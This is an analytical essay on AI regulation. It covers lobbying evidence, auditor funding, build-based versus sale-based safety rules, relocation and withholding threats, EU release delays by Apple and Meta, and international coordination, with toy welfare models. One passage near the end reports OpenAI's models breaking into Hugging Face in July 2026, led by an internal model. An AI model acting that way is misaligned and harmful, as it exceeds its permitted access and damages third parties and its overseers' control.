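In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of *information capture*. Researchers use this term for the usual worry about lobbying, that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. The study covered 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments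 and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

The word "alone" matters because a count of citations does not measure which ones officials believed, and a company's most useful evidence may be unpublished test results and costs that no university can cite. According to Axios, Anthropic's lobbyists also met members of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department in the second quarter of 2026, and such meetings do not appear in a file of comments.

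An official reply to a comment also doesn't prove that the comment influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Its author thinks agencies discuss comments partly to protect their rules in court.

### Ways to limit the influence

The Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure of political spending, stricter limits on coordination with candidates, and an end to the legal doctrine that lets companies spend without limit on elections. Disclosure is the easiest to achieve, but the two AI networks' main donors are already known, and that has not deterred them. Ending unlimited spending would require a Supreme Court reversal or a constitutional amendment, and it would also restrict the network that campaigns for stronger safeguards.

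Independent auditors could reduce the regulator's reliance on what developers tell it. California's working group on AI recommended outside audits, yet neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act requires them. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose its clients. Anthropic's letter therefore suggests that companies pay into a state-run fund that pays the auditors. This would remove the direct threat to strict auditors, though companies could still lobby over the size of the fund, and auditors may hope for a job at the companies they inspect.

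In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) would avoid the problem by writing fewer rules. He argues that large technology companies will shape any law written specifically for AI, and that courts can deal with most harms under general law on fraud, negligence and contracts. A judge applying an old principle is harder to lobby than a legislator drafting a new rule. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and as Guerreiro and colleagues showed, a developer that is too optimistic about its product will take too much risk even if it expects to pay for the damage.

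Making a rule harder to change helped against rewriting, but its effect on lobbying is mixed. Developers have less to gain by attacking the rule once it is in place, but more to gain by influencing its first version. If a developer values next year's profit at 95 percent of this year's, a floor of 0.4 instead of 0.5 is worth 0.018 to it for one year and 0.36 if the floor is permanent. A legislature therefore has the most reason to pay for independent advice before writing a rule when it plans to bind itself for a long time.

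## When developers can move or withhold a product

A developer that fails to change a rule may still be able to avoid it by moving abroad or by keeping its product off the market. Moving works against a *build-based* rule, which applies to models that a developer trains or runs in a territory, but not against a *sale-based* rule, which applies to products that people there can buy, wherever the developer built them.

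The EU's AI Act is mainly sale-based, because it covers foreign companies that put models on the European market. China's registration of services offered to the Chinese public is also sale-based. Some newer proposals, such as Amodei's call for a government power to block risky training, are build-based.

### What a threat to move is worth

Suppose that moving costs the developer in the running example 0.03, and that it can still sell to the same buyers from abroad. Under a build-based floor, its best alternative to complying is then worth 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.13 instead of 0. The participation constraint becomes

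0.16 − 0.2*s*² ≥ 0.13,

which holds for any floor up to 0.387. If the regulator sets a floor of 0.5 anyway, the developer leaves and drops its safeguards. Home buyers still gain 0.08, but harm is back at 0.2 and the profit goes abroad, so home welfare is −0.12.

| Rule | Developer builds | Safeguards | Developer's profit | Home welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at home | 0 | 0.160 | 0.040 |
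| Build-based floor of 0.387 | at home | 0.387 | 0.130 | 0.087 |
| Build-based floor of 0.5 | abroad | 0 | 0.130 | −0.120 |
| Sale-based floor of 0.5 | at home | 0.5 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

Under a sale-based floor, the developer would have to build the same safeguards after moving and would earn only 0.08, so it stays.

For a regulator that has only a build-based rule, lowering the floor from 0.5 to 0.387 in response to the threat reduces welfare by less than 0.003, while ignoring the threat reduces it by 0.21. The strictest floor the developer accepts depends heavily on the cost of moving. If that cost is 0.05 or more, the developer accepts the ideal floor of 0.5. If it is 0.01, the developer accepts a floor of at most 0.22, and if moving is free, no build-based floor works.

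Once the developer has left, the regulator would do better to ban the product, which would bring welfare back to 0. But a regulator with the power to ban sales could have written a sale-based rule from the start.

### When the developer is foreign from the start

A country that imports AI has no developer profit to protect. Under a sale-based floor of *s*, its welfare is 0.08 − 0.2(1 − *s*), which rises with *s* until the developer withdraws at about 0.89. A regulator with the same developer at home would set the floor at 0.5. Importers therefore have a reason to want stricter rules than exporters, even if both care equally about fraud victims.

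An importer's threat to block an unsafe product is also easier to believe. When the developer is at home, the unsafe product is worth 0.04 to the country, so the regulator is tempted to waive the rule. An unsafe import is worth −0.12, so the regulator would want to block it when the time came. Most of the largest AI developers are American or Chinese, so the EU is mainly an importer. An importer risks losing the product because the floor it likes best is very close to the level at which the developer would withhold it.

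### Two countries compete for one developer

Suppose two countries each have the demand of the running example. The developer sells in both but pays for safeguards only once, so it earns 0.32 − 0.2*s*². Both countries have build-based floors, and moving is free. The host country counts all of the developer's profit.

| Safeguards | Host's welfare | Other country's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
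| 0 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.02 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The two countries together do best with full safeguards. But if both require them, the country without the developer can cut its floor to 0.5, attract the developer and raise its own welfare from 0.08 to 0.25. The country that lost the developer then has a reason to go slightly below 0.5, and the two keep undercutting each other until the floor reaches zero. Economists call this a *race to the bottom*. Once the floor is at zero, the countries can still compete with subsidies and tax breaks.

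The race is slower where moving is expensive. If moving costs 0.03, the host can keep a floor of 0.387 even if the other country has none. The race also matters less to a host whose developer is mostly foreign-owned, since the host would lose only wages and taxes if the developer left.

Sale-based rules can reverse the result. Suppose the host has no floor, but the other country requires safeguards of 0.89 for anything sold there. The developer complies because access to that market is worth 0.16 and the safeguards cost 0.158. It can then use the same safeguards in the host country at no extra cost. Total welfare is 0.278, almost as much as with full safeguards, without any agreement between the governments.

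### When a large market's rule spreads

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the *Brussels effect* in 2012, after the many EU rules that companies follow worldwide. She gives five conditions for it. The market must be large, its regulators must be able to enforce the rule, and the rule must be strict. The rule must also apply to something that cannot easily move, such as consumers, and the company must find it impractical or too expensive to make different versions for different markets.

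In the running example, a market with a fifth of the demand would earn the developer only 0.032 before safeguard costs, so the strictest floor it could impose by itself is 0.4. It could still copy the larger market's floor, since the developer has already paid to meet it.

The last condition depends on whether the cost of safeguards rises with sales. If the cost is fixed, as in the running example, the developer gains nothing by leaving safeguards out elsewhere. If safeguards cost 0.5*s*² per unit sold, applying a level of 0.5 in a second, unregulated market would cut profit there from 0.160 to 0.114. The developer would keep a separate version for that market if doing so cost less than 0.046. Refusals that a developer trains into a model should therefore spread to unregulated markets more easily than filters that run on every request, because the developer can switch filters off by country.

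European influence also has competition. *AI report card update!* (2026), a note by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes a "Washington effect" and points to Britain, where a year of promises led to little binding AI law.

### How often companies withhold models from Europe

The best count of delayed and withheld releases comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of releases in the EU and 7 percent in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 percent in the EU and 15 percent in Britain.

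Most of the delayed models can't have been vital, since the EU only once had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. That model was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app arrived 71 days late. For a model sold for six months, a delay that long is more than a third of its commercial life. But software developers in the EU could use Claude 3 Opus through its API from the first day.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. But the study relies on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame the law for a delay rather than admit problems with its product.

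Britain is a useful comparison because it kept broadly the same data protection law after leaving the EU. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate is due to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If so, companies respond to how a government enforces a rule as well as to the rule's text. Language may also explain part of the gap, since a model that works well in American English needs little adaptation for Britain but more for Bulgaria.

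The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied for just ten months of the period studied, and enforcement began only after the data ended. Delays became less common over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that, after the American order that shut off Fable 5 worldwide, US security policy may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation is.

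### Apple and Siri AI

The largest dispute of 2026 over a withheld product concerns competition law. In June, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) announced that that year's software for European iPhones and iPads would not include its new assistant. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the biggest platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. Apple said regulators wanted it to let any AI assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection.

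The European Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", as ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports. In his account, Apple simply asked for an 18-month exemption. Apple says it needed those 18 months to phase in a secure intermediary for rival assistants. In both accounts, Siri AI would have had a head start on its competitors, but Apple and the Commission disagree about whether security required it.

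Apple's choice of devices supports its claim that the DMA is the reason. It is releasing Siri AI in the EU on Macs and on its Vision Pro headset, which the Commission has not brought under the DMA's platform duties. Data protection law and the AI Act apply to those devices too, so neither law can explain why Apple left out iPhones and iPads.

That does not settle whether Apple was unable to comply or preferred not to. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission. In early October, Gurman expected the delay to last about five more months at best. Apple had already called for the DMA's repeal in September 2025, saying the law was delaying features such as live translation on its earphones, but the Commission refused (Fortune, 2025).

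A developer can gain by withholding a product even if it would eventually comply. Suppose the developer in the running example earns 0.11 a year under a floor of 0.5 and 0.16 a year without it, and expects to sell the product for five years. Withholding it for five months costs the developer about 0.046 in earnings. If the regulator then drops the floor, the developer gains 0.05 a year for the remaining 55 months, or 0.229 in total. The developer therefore gains on average from withholding if the chance that the regulator drops the floor is above 20 percent.

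A company loses less by withholding a feature than by withholding a whole product. Most Europeans who want an iPhone will probably buy one without Siri AI, so Apple keeps most of its European profit while it bargains. A company that sells only an AI model would lose all of its European revenue by withholding it.

Apple also withheld an earlier set of AI features, Apple Intelligence, from the EU in 2024. It cited the DMA then too, though Taylor Wessing (2024) found the connection unclear. The features arrived in the spring of 2025, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.

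### Meta's licence for European developers

In 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Xataka On's *The EU Won't Receive Meta’s Next Major AI Models*. A text-only model would still be available.

The restriction is narrower than the announcement suggests. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal models from people who live in the EU and companies based there, but not from users of finished products that include the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that a company based outside the EU may build a product on these models and sell it in Europe. Its European staff may do the work, as long as they don't use the model for their own projects at home.

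A start-up in Boston can therefore sell Parisians a product that a start-up in Paris is not allowed to build. If Meta's main worry had been the AI Act, one would expect it to restrict sales in the EU instead, because the Act applies to products sold there. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, a model's original developer keeps its duties when others sell products built on the model in the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded that market. Meta's licence appears to allow such sales. The Act also covers text models, which Meta did not restrict.

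Data protection law is a better explanation, since GovAI found that images, audio and video faced greater barriers than text. But it doesn't explain why the licence lets European customers use products built with the models while barring European companies from building them. The clause may be a cautious lawyer's compromise, or Meta may have expected frustrated European start-ups to complain to their governments. Whatever the motive, the licence harms European developers while leaving much of the European market open to their foreign rivals.

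Meta did release its own assistant, Meta AI, in the EU, but about 18 months later than in the United States. It launched in 41 European countries with fewer features, according to Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities*, and Meta again complained about Europe's "complex regulatory system".

These cases weaken the argument for a Brussels effect in AI. Companies can easily turn a feature off for one region or change a licence, so strict rules may mean that Europeans get products later or with fewer features, instead of making products safer everywhere. The AI Act's duties to test a model and keep it secure are harder to confine to Europe, because they apply to the model that all customers share.

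### Threats to leave, and actual moves

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and it still sells there. The threat was hard to believe because the Act applies mainly to products sold in the EU, so avoiding it would have meant giving up European customers.

Developers sometimes move their headquarters, but safety rules are seldom the obvious reason. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025, more likely because of American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies than because of any Chinese rule about safeguards. Taxes and access to investors or chips can also decide where a company settles.

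A new data centre is even weaker evidence that a rule drove a developer out, because the choice of site also depends on cheap electricity, land and a connection to the grid. A developer that trains a model in Texas and sells it in France has the same duties under the AI Act as one that trains it in France. Anyone who blames a rule for a move would therefore have to show that moving released the developer from it.

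European legislators have not always distinguished between the two kinds of rule. Arba Kokalari, who helped steer the Digital Omnibus through the European Parliament, presented it as a way to keep technology companies building and staying in Europe, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. But the duties the Omnibus postponed would also apply to a company that left and kept selling in Europe. Postponing them lowers the cost of doing business in Europe and may help small European firms survive, but it gives companies little reason to build there rather than elsewhere.

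### What carbon pricing suggests about relocation

Environmental economists have studied relocation for much longer. Martin, Muûls, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *Industry Compensation under Relocation Risk*, interviewed managers of manufacturing firms about the EU's Emissions Trading Scheme. The scheme, a build-based rule, makes factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. To discourage firms from moving, the EU gave free permits to industries that emitted a lot of carbon or faced strong foreign competition. The interviewers asked whether carbon pricing would lead a firm to move production or close.

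They found that the EU gave out far too many permits for the risk it prevented. Giving them to the firms whose decisions the permits were most likely to change could have cut the total risk of job losses by more than half at no extra cost.

In the running example, complying with a build-based floor of 0.5 costs the developer 0.05 and moving costs 0.03, so a payment of 0.02 is enough to keep it from moving. Covering its whole compliance cost would waste 0.03. A developer whose moving cost is 0.06 would stay without any payment. As with safeguard costs, though, the regulator would have to rely on figures that developers have a reason to distort.

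The findings about overpayment probably carry over to AI better than any estimate of how many firms would move. A steelworks can't move its furnaces, whereas an AI developer can rent computing power abroad and copy its model there in hours, though its researchers may be reluctant to move. The interviews also recorded what managers expected, not what their firms later did, and managers hoping for free permits had a reason to exaggerate.

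### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to base a rule on sales, and the EU has since moved toward this for carbon by charging importers for the emissions from producing certain goods. The Commission can already restrict or recall an AI model, and its spokesman publicly raised that option in September 2026 after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). But European users lose the product if the developer refuses to comply.

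Sale-based rules also miss harm that doesn't come from local sales. If half the fraud that reaches a country comes from people using the model abroad, a floor of 0.5 on local sales prevents only a quarter of the harm, unless the developer uses the same safeguards everywhere. A model can also do harm before anyone sells it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a model that OpenAI used only internally had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover such models even if their developer never releases them. Outside the EU, though, a government would probably need a build-based rule to control what happens inside a laboratory.

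*Mutual recognition* means each country accepts products the other has approved, which saves developers from repeating tests and paperwork. But it also lets a developer choose its regulator. If one country requires 0.5 and the other 0.2, the developer will get approval from the second and sell in both, saving 0.042. It can then escape a sale-based rule as easily as a build-based one, and without the cost of moving. Mutual recognition is therefore safe only between countries with similar standards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American states and other governments broadly agree on how to regulate the most advanced models but disagree over key definitions and scope. Developers would look for easier approval where those definitions and scope differ.

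An international agreement on a common floor would stop the race to the bottom and could cover training as well as sales. In the game with two countries, full safeguards give the host 0.20 and the other country 0.08, so the other country would gain 0.17 by breaking the agreement and offering a floor of 0.5. If the host shared the developer's profit of 0.12 equally, each country would get 0.14 and the gain from cheating would fall to 0.11. The countries would still need a way to detect and punish cheating.

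Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects that governments will have to choose between letting companies exploit differences between countries' rules and dividing the world into separate markets. That may push countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, though he thinks rivalry over AI will make wider agreement difficult. A club that controlled access to a large enough market could impose its rules on developers outside it. It would have less power over a developer that earned most of its money elsewhere, and almost none over one that used its models only in its own country.
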